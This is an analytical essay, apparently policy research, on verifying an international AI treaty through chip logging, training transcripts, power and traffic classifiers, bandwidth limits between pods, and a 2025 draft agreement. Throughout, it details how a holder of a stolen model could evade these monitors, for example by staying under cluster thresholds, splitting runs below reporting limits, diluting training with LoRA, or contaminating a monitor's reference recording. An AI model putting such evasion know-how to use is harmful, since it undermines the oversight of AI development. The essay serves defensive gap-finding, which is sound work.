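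But the paper also contains most of what a stricter rule would need. Shavit notes in a footnote that chips could also take snapshots during inference, which inspectors could verify. In another footnote, the owner supplies transcripts for all the runs on the sampled chips. He also suggests requiring every training run to start from a known random seed, a rule that a model built on someone else's weights would fail. Choi and colleagues list, among the things a verifier may want to check, whether a developer started from weights produced by an earlier training run. One motive they give for hiding this is to save computation by copying another's work. A treaty could therefore use the scheme to test for copied models by requiring owners to explain snapshots taken during inference as well as training. This extension is an interpretation of the design, and Shavit does not propose it.

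Such an extension would take less work than it sounds, because a company needs to prove a model's history only once, even if it runs that model on 50,000 chips. Inspectors then only have to match each snapshot to a model they have already checked. A monthly sample of 1,000 chips would yield about 3,000 snapshots, many of them from the same few models.

Honest parties that run models they didn't train pose a harder problem. A university that downloads an openly released model has no transcript, and neither does a bank that pays a developer for a private copy. If the verifier treated them all as suspects, a missing history would be weak evidence of wrongdoing. The verifier would need a list of openly released weights, and it would need developers to confirm which customers have their models. A party that can neither prove a history nor point to a legitimate source would then stand out. Even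 the original developer of a model trained before the treaty could give only an incomplete history, because it didn't derive the starting weights and data order from a certified seed.

Thousands of firms fine-tune existing models, which gives a verifier many more cases to check. One possible answer is to link each model to its predecessor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer publishes hashes of the starting and final weights for every fine-tuning run, with a zero-knowledge proof of the training in between. If every run came with such a pair, a verifier could trace a model back step by step to a random start or a public release. With a copied model, the verifier would reach weights that nobody had declared. The scheme is meant to show that developers followed rules about their data, and using it to trace stolen models would require other developers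 to publish matching hashes.

### Sixteen chips among 100,000

Even under the stricter rule, an inspector has to find a chip that ran the model, which is easy for a large training run. If the run occupies 50,000 of 100,000 chips, a sample of ten would include at least one of them 99.9 per cent of the time. But if a copied model runs on 16 of those 100,000 chips, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of the 16 only about 15 per cent of the time.

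| Chips running the model | Chance of a hit in one sample of 1,000 | Chance over twelve monthly samples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 62% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | practically certain | practically certain |

The figures assume that every sampled chip on the job logged at least one snapshot of the model. If chips take snapshots at random, at a rate of 0.1 a day, the chance for 16 chips falls slightly, to 14 per cent a month. Raising that chance to 90 per cent within one month would take a sample of more than 14,000 chips.

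Inspectors are more likely to find a stolen model the longer it runs. If it runs on the same 16 registered chips for a year, they have about an 85 per cent chance of finding it, which might deter a state that fears exposure. But someone who uses the model for only a month, say for one weapons project, would probably escape. The calculation also assumes that all 16 chips have the logging firmware and belong to the pool from which inspectors draw. Shavit's directory is supposed to prevent large untracked stocks of chips, but a treaty that exempted small clusters would remove these 16 from the pool and reduce the chance that inspectors find the model to zero.

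If a state runs a thousand copies of a stolen model on 13,000 registered H100s at declared sites, any reasonable sample of registered chips will almost certainly include some of them. With 100,000 chips in the directory, a sample of 1,000 would include about 130. Inspectors would then have hashes of the copied model, and whether they asked about them would depend only on the rule on inference.

If the 13,000 chips are instead in a hidden cluster, nobody reads their logs, so logging adds nothing to the registry checks until someone finds the cluster.

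### When the history comes with the model

Checking for a missing training transcript can help identify a copied model only if the transcript wasn't copied too. A thief may take both, and a government that gives a model to an ally can include the transcript.

The full transcript is harder to steal than the weights, mainly because it is much larger. The 11.5 trillion tokens of training text in the earlier example take up roughly 46 terabytes, at about four bytes per token. A hundred checkpoints of one terabyte each add another 100 terabytes. Sending all this over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly two weeks, compared with a little over two hours for the final weights alone, which gives the developer far more time to notice. Size is not an obstacle to a deliberate transfer, because the supplier can ship the data on hard drives.

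A genuine transcript submitted under the wrong party's name would pass every test described by Choi and colleagues, because everything else in it is true. The verifier could still notice the same seed and weights appearing twice if the original developer also belongs to the treaty and has submitted its own transcript. This check fails if the developer is outside the treaty or never declared the model.

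Chip logs would provide the other clue. A training run of a million chip-days leaves about 100,000 hashes of half-trained weights in the logs of the party that ran it. If that party owns 100,000 chips, the logs from a sample of 1,000 chips should contain around 1,000 of these hashes. A party that received the finished model would have none in its logs. It could claim that it trained the model before logging began, on rented chips, or on chips it has since destroyed, but the verifier could check those claims against the registry. Because an honest developer would have the hashes, this comparison would detect a copied model even if it came with its full training history. Chips would need to keep their logs for years, and inspectors would need to look for missing entries as well as unexplained ones.

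### Training a copied model further

Fine-tuning a copied model is training, so it falls within the scheme's purpose regardless of how the scheme treats inference. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original run. In the earlier example, 1 per cent is 10,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for ten days. Around 630 of those chips would log at least one snapshot, and a sample of 1,000 chips out of 100,000 would have a 99.8 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A smaller fine-tuning run, on 16 chips for five days, would have only about a 6 per cent chance of appearing in the sample.

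Once inspectors have such a snapshot, the owner has to produce a transcript of the fine-tuning. It can do so honestly because it did the work, and re-running the training would confirm the transcript. But the run started from a finished frontier model, and under Shavit's suggested rule it should have started from a random seed. Inspectors would notice the copied model if the treaty enforces that rule. If the treaty only limits the size of each run, the owner can truthfully report a small one, and inspectors may never ask about the starting weights. A workable rule would also have to accept declared or openly released weights as a starting point, since a ban on building on any earlier model would outlaw most ordinary fine-tuning.

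### How ready the parts are

No AI chip on the market logs its weights for a treaty verifier. Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Proof of training, including Shavit's logging, and counting FLOP on the chip itself both fall in the third category, which covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and that it would take about four more years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of about five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart had rated on-chip weight logging at slightly below medium feasibility, with one to five years of development.

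Some of the components already exist. The H100's attestation feature, which remote location checks rely on, can also prove which signed firmware the chip is running. But Nvidia designed it to protect cloud customers from one another, not to withstand an owner who can tamper with the chip in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart see promise in a separate secure processor beside the AI chip that saves snapshots of its memory and destroys the chip if somebody opens the enclosure. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

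Work on transcripts has moved faster than work on hardware. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) certifies training runs by combining quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands to replay part of the run. The method also lets a verifier check whether particular data were in the training set. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, including runs split over several chips, and report little extra work for the developer. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a training run that its title calls fully auditable. Both papers come from a research setting in which developers want to be believed, whereas a treaty would have to deal with states that may want to deceive and with models hundreds of times larger.

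The chip's security is probably the weakest part of this method for detecting copied models. Ansari expects that a state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and rewire its circuits, but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one by one. That would be enough protection against a secret training run on 10,000 chips. But the same laboratory could rewire 16 chips, and inspectors would have to find signs of tampering on one of them.

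Hardware is also replaced slowly, so for several years after the first logging chips go on sale, most chips in use would keep no record unless somebody fitted them with an add-on. The holder of a copied model could keep using the chips it already has, as it could if chip sales were cut off.

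## Monitoring that tells training from inference

Inspectors could sort a data centre's work into training and inference from outside, by measuring how much power the chips draw or how much data passes between them. This would be less intrusive than reading logs and transcripts. Scher and Thiergart examine this approach in detail, asking how a state could show that the chips at a known site are not taking part in a large training run.

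The simplest way to prove that chips aren't training a model is to unplug them. Scher and Thiergart would reserve this for emergencies, because the chips may be earning a lot of money or running critical services. They want methods that stop large training runs but let permitted work, mostly inference, continue. Barnett argues that a treaty permitting inference would win more support, which is another reason to allow it. The 2025 draft agreement also allows inference, so it needs a way to distinguish inference from training.

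An operator can leave some chip-hours unexplained if it shows that they are too few for a banned training run. This argument is known as compute accounting. Suppose an operator can explain 95 per cent of the work done by 10,000 chips over 100 days. The remaining 50,000 chip-days are a twentieth of the million-chip-day run in the earlier example. However, chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 FLOP on paper may use 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could hide other work in the difference.

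### Power, traffic and memory

Training usually keeps chips busier than inference does. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, processing a batch of data and exchanging the resulting updates before starting again. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, this synchronized work made the data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts at a time. Inference runs on smaller groups of chips that exchange little data, and it leaves the weights in memory unchanged.

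Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible it would be to use each of these differences, and how long development would take.

| What the verifier uses | Feasibility | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw or how busy the chips are | Medium | Under 1 year | Operator can slow training down |
| Changes to weights in memory | Medium | Under 3 years | Nobody has worked out how to measure them |
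| Number of chips on one job | Low | Under 1 year | Operator can split the job |
| Numerical precision of the arithmetic | Low | Under 1 year | Some training also uses low precision |
| Recorded signatures of permitted work | High | Under 2 years | Inspectors need temporary access to code |
| Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years | Better methods of distributed training |

An operator could disguise training as inference by slowing it down, and this weakness matters most when the operator is a state. If training keeps chips 40 per cent busy and inference 20 per cent, training at half speed would keep them as busy as inference does. The training would then need twice the time or twice the chips, which a government might willingly accept. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, the published successes in classifying workloads came from studies in which nobody was trying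 to hide anything. Several experiments in 2026 have since tested classifiers against operators who try to hide their training.

### Classifiers against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. The readings were taken once a second over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop model to data-centre chips. A classifier trained on them distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training. A single check of 10,000 chips, none of them training, would therefore raise about 300 false alarms.

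The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and retraining the classifier on them. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and switched to other work whenever the copy began to flag training. Some of these tactics initially escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on other disguises of this kind, the classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of those it had not been trained on. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, because the traffic between chips provided further evidence.

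All this assumes that the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the machine can forge them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an H200. The study made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier used these to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training was distinguishable mainly by a brief dip in current when the chip updates the weights.

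They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, and tested each one on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training in every case except diluted LoRA, which places short training updates between long stretches of inference. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The classifier caught diluted LoRA 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and adding a rule that detects the dip in current raised this to at least 98 per cent. This matters for copied models because LoRA is a natural way to adapt a model that somebody else has trained.

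### Signatures of declared work

A verifier can learn what the declared work looks like and investigate anything else, instead of learning what training looks like. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are running, say, a particular model on a particular cluster, and record the power draw and traffic. They would not need to see the code again as long as later measurements matched. To evade this check, an operator would have to imitate a specific workload, which is harder than avoiding a resemblance to training.

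*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea on one H200 running a very small model, with 168 million weights. The method learned only from recordings of inference and the idle chip, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

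It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. One event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if each of 10,000 chips behaved this way, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would need a way to combine the signals before investigating any of them.

The monitor's weak point is its reference recording. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, or a minute and a half of training in about half an hour. The monitor then missed every window of the best-hidden training run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors are more likely to notice if someone accidentally leaves one kind of declared work out of the recording, because the monitor usually raises constant alarms when that work runs.

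### A meter on the whole building

Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on a building's power supply instead. A large training run repeats a cycle of computing and exchanging updates about once a second, and the method tracks this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations with a meter that takes only two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

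Varying the amount of work in each cycle hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but over a day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of these disguised runs. Small training experiments suggested that this variation would also require 93 to 267 per cent more computation for the same result. The power traces came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

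In both the honest and the dishonest case, the simulated data centre has four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background, which together use a tenth of the peak power. The method looks for one dominant training run and treats the rest as normal. A party that fine-tuned a copied model with a few per cent of a site's power would therefore look much like the honest party in this simulation.

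### Limits on bandwidth between pods

A verifier can also make large training runs impractical, which removes much of the need to recognise them. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each pod but only a very slow link to the outside.

The proposal relies on training producing far more network traffic than inference. In a typical large training run, many pods each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step, they must combine their updates by sending one number for each weight. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod doing inference receives and sends only text. At 40,000 tokens a second and 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

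Developers can narrow this gap. Experiments suggest that pods could combine their updates once every 100 steps and compress them by a factor of about 100, which would reduce the traffic to 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second (one megabit), which leaves enough bandwidth for text inference but would make even this reduced-traffic training about 100 times slower. If a developer instead split the layers of one model between pods, the limit would hold training to about 12.5 tokens a second, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's run.

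Inspectors could check the cables and switches by eye and leave cameras behind, without access to any code. They might have to enclose each pod in a metal cage to block hidden radio links. Loading Llama 3.1 405B through the slow link would take 75 days, so a switch would have to open the fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. The bandwidth limit might also rule out generating images and video. Scher and Thiergart describe their figures as illustrative, and future training methods could require a lower limit.

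The arrangement would do little to hinder the holder of a copied model. A pod of 128 H100s has enough memory for nine copies of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example, and the holder could load the weights in under a minute while the fast connection was open. Training such a model from scratch inside one pod would take 21 years, but fine-tuning that needed 1 per cent as much computation would take 78 days, and the limit has no effect on work done within the pod.

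Much smaller pods would change this. Four H100s cannot hold a one-terabyte model, and Scher and Thiergart mention that bandwidth limits could restrict inference on very large models. Such limits would hinder an honest developer running its own model as much as someone running a copied one, and would give inspectors no reason to suspect either.

### Two kinds of registry

Measurements are more useful when inspectors can compare them with what the operator says it is doing. In a low-detail registry of chip use, the operator lists each job's size, its model and project, and whether it is training or inference. A registry of training transcripts holds the full records that Shavit's scheme relies on.

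The low-detail registry reveals far less information, but nobody re-runs the work to check it. Scher and Thiergart don't consider it a strong guarantee because they think an operator could probably falsify both the entries and the measurements meant to support them. An operator could also enter one large training run as many small ones. Scher and Thiergart rate a transcript registry as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under a year, though the trusted cluster for re-running the transcripts might take one to six years.

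Only the "which model" entry in the low-detail registry bears on a copied model. The holder of a copy would expose itself by entering the true name, so it would presumably enter the name of an open model of similar size or make one up. To catch this, the sensors would have to tell inference on one model from inference on another. The classifiers described above sort work into broad classes such as training and inference. Kimpson used only one language model, so that study did not test whether a classifier can tell language models apart.

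Finer distinctions may be possible. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identified types of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but its detailed measurements added at least 1,200 per cent to the running time. Even a precise measurement would probably reflect a model's size and structure more than the values of its weights, so the holder of a stolen or transferred model could declare a model of its own with the same structure. Very sensitive probes could also open the side channel that Barnett mentions. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have already recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from such signals, so a treaty's monitoring equipment could help someone steal a model.

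### Reinforcement learning

Training is easiest to distinguish from inference in pretraining, where the computer updates the weights after every batch of text. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task may run to thousands of tokens of reasoning or code, and generating it is ordinary inference. The computer updates the weights only after a program or another model has scored the attempts.

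By the earlier rule of thumb, generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it. If the developer trains once on everything the model writes, a quarter of the operations are inference. If it keeps only one attempt in four, the share rises to 57 per cent. Chips are also less busy during inference. With the 20 and 40 per cent mentioned above, inference would take up 73 per cent of the chip time in the second case. (These are illustrations, and the real share depends on the method and the task.)

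A run like this looks rather like diluted LoRA, with long stretches of inference between short updates. The operator could also do the inference and the updates on separate pods. Most pods would generate attempts and send them as text, which fits through a one-megabit link, to a single pod that updated the weights. The other pods would occasionally need the new weights, which they could load whenever the fast connection was open. Sensors on most of the chips would correctly detect inference, even though the work as a whole was training.

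Scher and Thiergart foresee a related problem with synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from. If generating this data came to require more compute than training on it, bandwidth limits would not restrict most of the computation. Ansari expects the distinction between training and inference to become a less reliable basis for rules, because the two may come to look more alike and because models can gain ability from longer inference alone.

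### What the sensors would record

At a declared site, even a monitor that perfectly distinguished training from inference would not flag inference on a copied model. The operator would report inference, the sensors would confirm it, and the record would be the same as that of an honest party running its own model or an open one. Scher and Thiergart don't say this about copied models, but it follows from the rule that inference is allowed. Inference-only chips, which they also suggest, could still run the copied model.

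The signature method is a partial exception. If inspectors had recorded the signatures of only the declared models, a copied model with a different structure might set off an alarm, though nobody has yet tested this. Inspectors could then ask to see the code. But the holder could also present the copied model as its own work from the start and let inspectors record its signature. Inspectors would then learn that the holder had a capable model, but they would need a training history to find out whether the holder had trained it.

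Further training of the copied model gives the sensors more to detect. In the example with 1,000 chips running for ten days, probes on the chips would very probably reveal the training if the operator had declared only inference. If the operator declared it as fine-tuning and the treaty allowed runs of that size, the measurements would match the declaration and would look the same as those from an honest party fine-tuning an open model.

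A hidden cluster also has no sensors until someone finds it, and small sites may have none either. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training may force a treaty to monitor sites with only a few hundred chips, but they still hope to exempt small sites to keep costs down. An office with thirteen H100s would probably remain exempt.

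## The 2025 draft agreement to consolidate chips in declared sites

Most of the checks described so far appear in one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), on which Barnett bases his analysis. It gives the full text of fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons and precedents for each. Barnett and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want governments to postpone, possibly for decades, the creation of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

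The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the records, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the limits on training and cluster size, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

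*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, August 2025) described a ceiling of eight H100-equivalents for clusters outside monitored sites. The November draft raised it to 16. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, also uses 16 but replaces the US–Chinese council with a new international agency. Scher and colleagues later published their main text in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. They kept the limits there but left the agreement's articles in the longer online version.

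### Three limits on training

Article IV bans training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP and post-training of more than 10^23 FLOP. Post-training includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect, so the lower limit would apply to further training of today's frontier models, whoever holds them. Parties must report runs above 10^22 FLOP before starting them, but need not report smaller ones.

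The report contains the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the site and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, since a new method would suggest forbidden research. The technical body can ask for checkpoints during the run and the finished model afterwards, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The rules on the If Anyone Builds It website are more lenient, because a run may go ahead if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days.

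Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training, so they limit training computation instead. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the computation used for strong open models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24). The frontier run in the earlier example, at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is 35 times the limit. They leave a margin below the open models because training methods keep improving. Even at the low-end estimate they use, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, a run at the limit three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips.

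Freezing training at this level would probably make a stolen frontier model more valuable, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss. A state without such a model could no longer legally train one, and the research restrictions would keep better models from replacing existing ones. A stolen copy might then stay at the frontier for decades, whereas today it falls behind within months. Access to commercial AI services would reduce the temptation to steal one, but a state may not want to do its weapons research on a foreign company's servers.

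### From the factory to the declared site

Article V applies to clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building reach the limit, and a third exceeds it.

Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party must find all its clusters above this size, move them into declared sites and give the technical body a registry of them. The registry lists the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. Parties must update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

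Arms control treaties offer precedents for most of this. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons sites. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production plants for inspection. Concentrating the chips is also meant to let other governments disable them quickly if a party breaks the agreement and races to build superintelligence.

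Owners would keep their chips, though the owner of a smaller cluster might have to send it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. A large data centre could stay in place once inspectors had equipped it. Appendix D, which plans the search for existing chips, has a slower timetable than Article V. It puts clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the rest. Someone running a copied model on 50 H100s might therefore go unnoticed for most of two years even if the search went to plan.

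Article VI covers new chips. Monitoring starts in the factories that make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, and continues through packaging, testing and sale until each chip is installed in a declared site. A factory that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. Parties can normally buy chips from one another, but buying chipmaking equipment requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, since a state might build up its own industry and then withdraw. Non-parties normally can't buy chips or chipmaking equipment.

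Read literally, Article VI requires every new AI chip to go to a declared site, so the small unmonitored clusters that Article V permits would have to consist of older chips. Over the years, this would reduce the hardware on which someone could secretly run a copied model. But Article V also allows for chip sales outside these sites, which parties need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor, so the two articles are not fully consistent.

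Under Article VII, parties accept continuous monitoring of how their declared chips operate. The technical body can choose among inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, functions built into the chips, operators' own declarations and reruns of declared work. If none of these gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. The stated aim is to prevent prohibited activities such as large-scale training.

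Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they see no political will for it. They believe it would take another two to five years to develop adequate monitoring functions inside chips, and one or two more to fit them to existing chips. Until then, inspectors would have to work on site. For comparison, they note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. They give no total cost, but acknowledge that the agreement would hurt the AI industry and financial markets and might expose sensitive information to inspectors.

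### A terabyte of weights under the limit

The cluster limit is set in operations per second. Scher and colleagues chose this measure because it determines how long a training run takes, and they consider memory less important. But memory matters for running a copied model, and clusters of the same speed can have very different amounts of it.

| Largest cluster allowed outside declared sites | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Copies of a one-terabyte model |
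|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1.28 TB | 1 |
| 16 H200s | 16 | 2.26 TB | 2 |
| 107 H20s | Just under 16 | 10.3 TB | 10 |

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to comply with US export controls. By the usually quoted specifications, it performs 148 trillion operations a second, compared with the H100's 990 trillion, but has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. At that speed, 107 H20s perform 15,836 trillion operations a second, just under the limit of 15,840 trillion.

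Even one copy can do a lot of work. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 500 billion weights that uses only 50 billion of them for each token would need 10^11 operations per token. At 20 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would then produce about 30,000 tokens a second, or more than two and a half billion a day. The true figure would be lower, because the weights would leave only 280 gigabytes of memory free and long tasks need a lot of it. With a single copy loaded, the 107 H20s would have 33 times as much free memory, enough to work on many long tasks at once.

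Monitoring under the agreement would not detect this small undeclared use, because the owner has no duty to declare the chips, report the work or admit an inspector. The main obstacle to such use is the price of the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which would deter many criminal groups but hardly any states.

A state could also set up many such clusters in separate buildings. Article V forbids breaking up a large cluster to evade the rules, and chips that work together over a network count as one cluster wherever they are. But copies of a finished model only need to exchange text. The connection limit of 25 gigabits a second is roughly 37,000 times the traffic of the busy inference pod in the earlier example. Traffic measurements would be very unlikely to reveal that fifty such clusters were working on the same project, so inspectors would need other evidence to treat them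 as one.

### Fine-tuning in half an hour

Adapting a copied model also takes little computation. At six operations per active weight for each token, fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes

6 × 50 billion × 100 million = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, or several hundred books. The run would have to be more than 300 times larger to need reporting, and more than 30 times larger even if the model used all 500 billion weights for every token.

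Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which a party must report a training run. They assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the usual 16-bit kind but about twice as fast on an H100. At that pace, the fine-tuning would take about half an hour. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would take about five hours.

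The same cluster would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which the authors call "somewhat impractical" for anyone trying to evade the ban on unmonitored chips. But the ban on post-training, which covers further training of a copied frontier model, starts at 10^23 FLOP. The cluster would reach that in about 73 days, which a state would not find impractical. The authors don't mention this lower limit when they explain why they chose 16 chips.

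Memory is a tighter constraint than speed here too. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight, the correction to it and a running record of past corrections. For 500 billion weights, that comes to 8 terabytes, far more than 16 H100s have. Their owner would have to use a method such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The 107 H20s have enough memory to retrain every weight. The limit doesn't count memory, so it allows much deeper changes to a copied model with H20s than with H100s.

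If the holder of a stolen or transferred model trained it further using more than 10^22 FLOP and reported the run as required, inspectors would learn of the model. The holder would have to hand over the data and code and, on request, the model. Article IV doesn't require the holder to say where the starting weights came from, though the technical body may ask for further documents. If the holder falsely claimed to have started from an openly released model, inspectors could discover the lie by comparing the two sets of weights. If it claimed to have trained the original itself before the agreement took effect, inspectors would have no earlier report to check.

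The holder might also avoid reporting by stopping each run just short of 10^22 FLOP and starting another. The articles do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count as one. Their definition of training includes reinforcement learning, but they do not specify whether the compute a model uses to generate text during reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

### A thousand copies, hidden or declared

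Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate clusters of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they say it is unclear whether anyone could find a cluster of 1,000. The agreement therefore has a fair chance of detecting a thousand copies running on a hidden cluster of 13,000 H100s. Measuring clusters by speed is misleading here too, because a thousand copies of a one-terabyte model would also fit on 11,000 H20s, which amount to only about 1,640 H100-equivalents. Each copy would run more slowly on H20s. The 11,000 chips would still need a large building and several megawatts of power, so this cluster would be easier to find than its speed suggests.

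Running the same thousand copies at a declared site would be legal. The notes on Article V give "running old models" as an example of permitted work, which would include a copied model from before the agreement. Sensors that distinguish training from inference would confirm the operator's report. Article VII mentions declarations of what the chips are doing, but the technical body would decide what these contain, including whether operators must name their models.

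Article VII also allows sites that matter for national security to give foreign inspectors less physical access in exchange for more automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest this to make the agreement acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies. These organizations are also the most likely to run a stolen foreign model, so inspectors would have the least physical access to the sites where such a model is most likely to be.

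States outside the agreement would find it harder to get chips, but could still rent them. Article VI lets customers in non-party states use declared data centres over the internet, under the same monitoring for banned training as everyone else. Scher and colleagues mention that parties could go further and stop non-parties from renting chips or using AI models online. They don't propose a similar rule against non-parties holding a copy of a model, which requires no online access.

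### No rule on holding weights

None of the fifteen articles forbids a party to hold a copied model, requires developers to secure their weights, or regulates the transfer of weights between parties. Appendices C and D contain no such rule either. This gap is surprising because Scher and colleagues quote treaties that ban transfers. Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to transfer their weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and the protocol on blinding laser weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention contain similar bans. Scher and colleagues apply the idea to chips and chipmaking equipment but not to models.

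Some articles would cover extreme cases. Article I bans the deployment of superintelligence by any means, so it would apply to a stolen one. Article XII allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone working towards superintelligence, but it would not cover a state that only ran a copy of a current model. Article VIII forbids parties to support banned research, including by providing "controlled tools". Giving another state a model to automate AI research might count as such support, although the article doesn't mention weights.

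The articles on gathering information have the same emphasis. Article IX provides for interviews with AI researchers, especially those who have worked on restricted topics, but a state needs few such people to run a model that someone else built. Article X protects whistleblowers who report violations or a serious risk of human extinction, which might not cover an employee who revealed that a government was using a stolen frontier model. Article XIII lets the technical body test only models that come from declared training. It also keeps parties from gaining access to models they did not train, unless the owner agrees. This protects developers during the tests but does not affect a deliberate transfer, because the owner has agreed to it.

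Article XV, on withdrawal, comes closest to a rule on possession. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and help the others certify that it will be unable to deploy dangerous systems, including systems "above the Agreement thresholds". Any copied frontier model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP seems to fit that description. But the only specific measure is to remove or disable the state's chipmaking equipment and its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The state could keep enough chips to run the model, and nobody can prove that it has deleted the weights.

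The agreement would also create new opportunities for theft. If a developer post-trains a closed frontier model with more than 10^22 FLOP, the technical body can ask for the finished weights, so over time it might collect many of the world's best models. Article IV requires it to maintain "robust security practices" and forbids inspectors to carry data away from the training site. Yet Article X obliges the technical body to pass everything relevant to compliance to the United States and China, without filtering. Read literally, this might include the weights, contrary to the protection in Article XIII. That is presumably unintended, but a final text would need to rule it out. Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It* carries a similar risk, because the agency would need the models at its own facility to repeat declared work there.

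Appendix B lists steps that governments could take now, before an agreement. It recommends better security for AI projects to keep models from terrorists and rogue states, but no article of the draft requires this.

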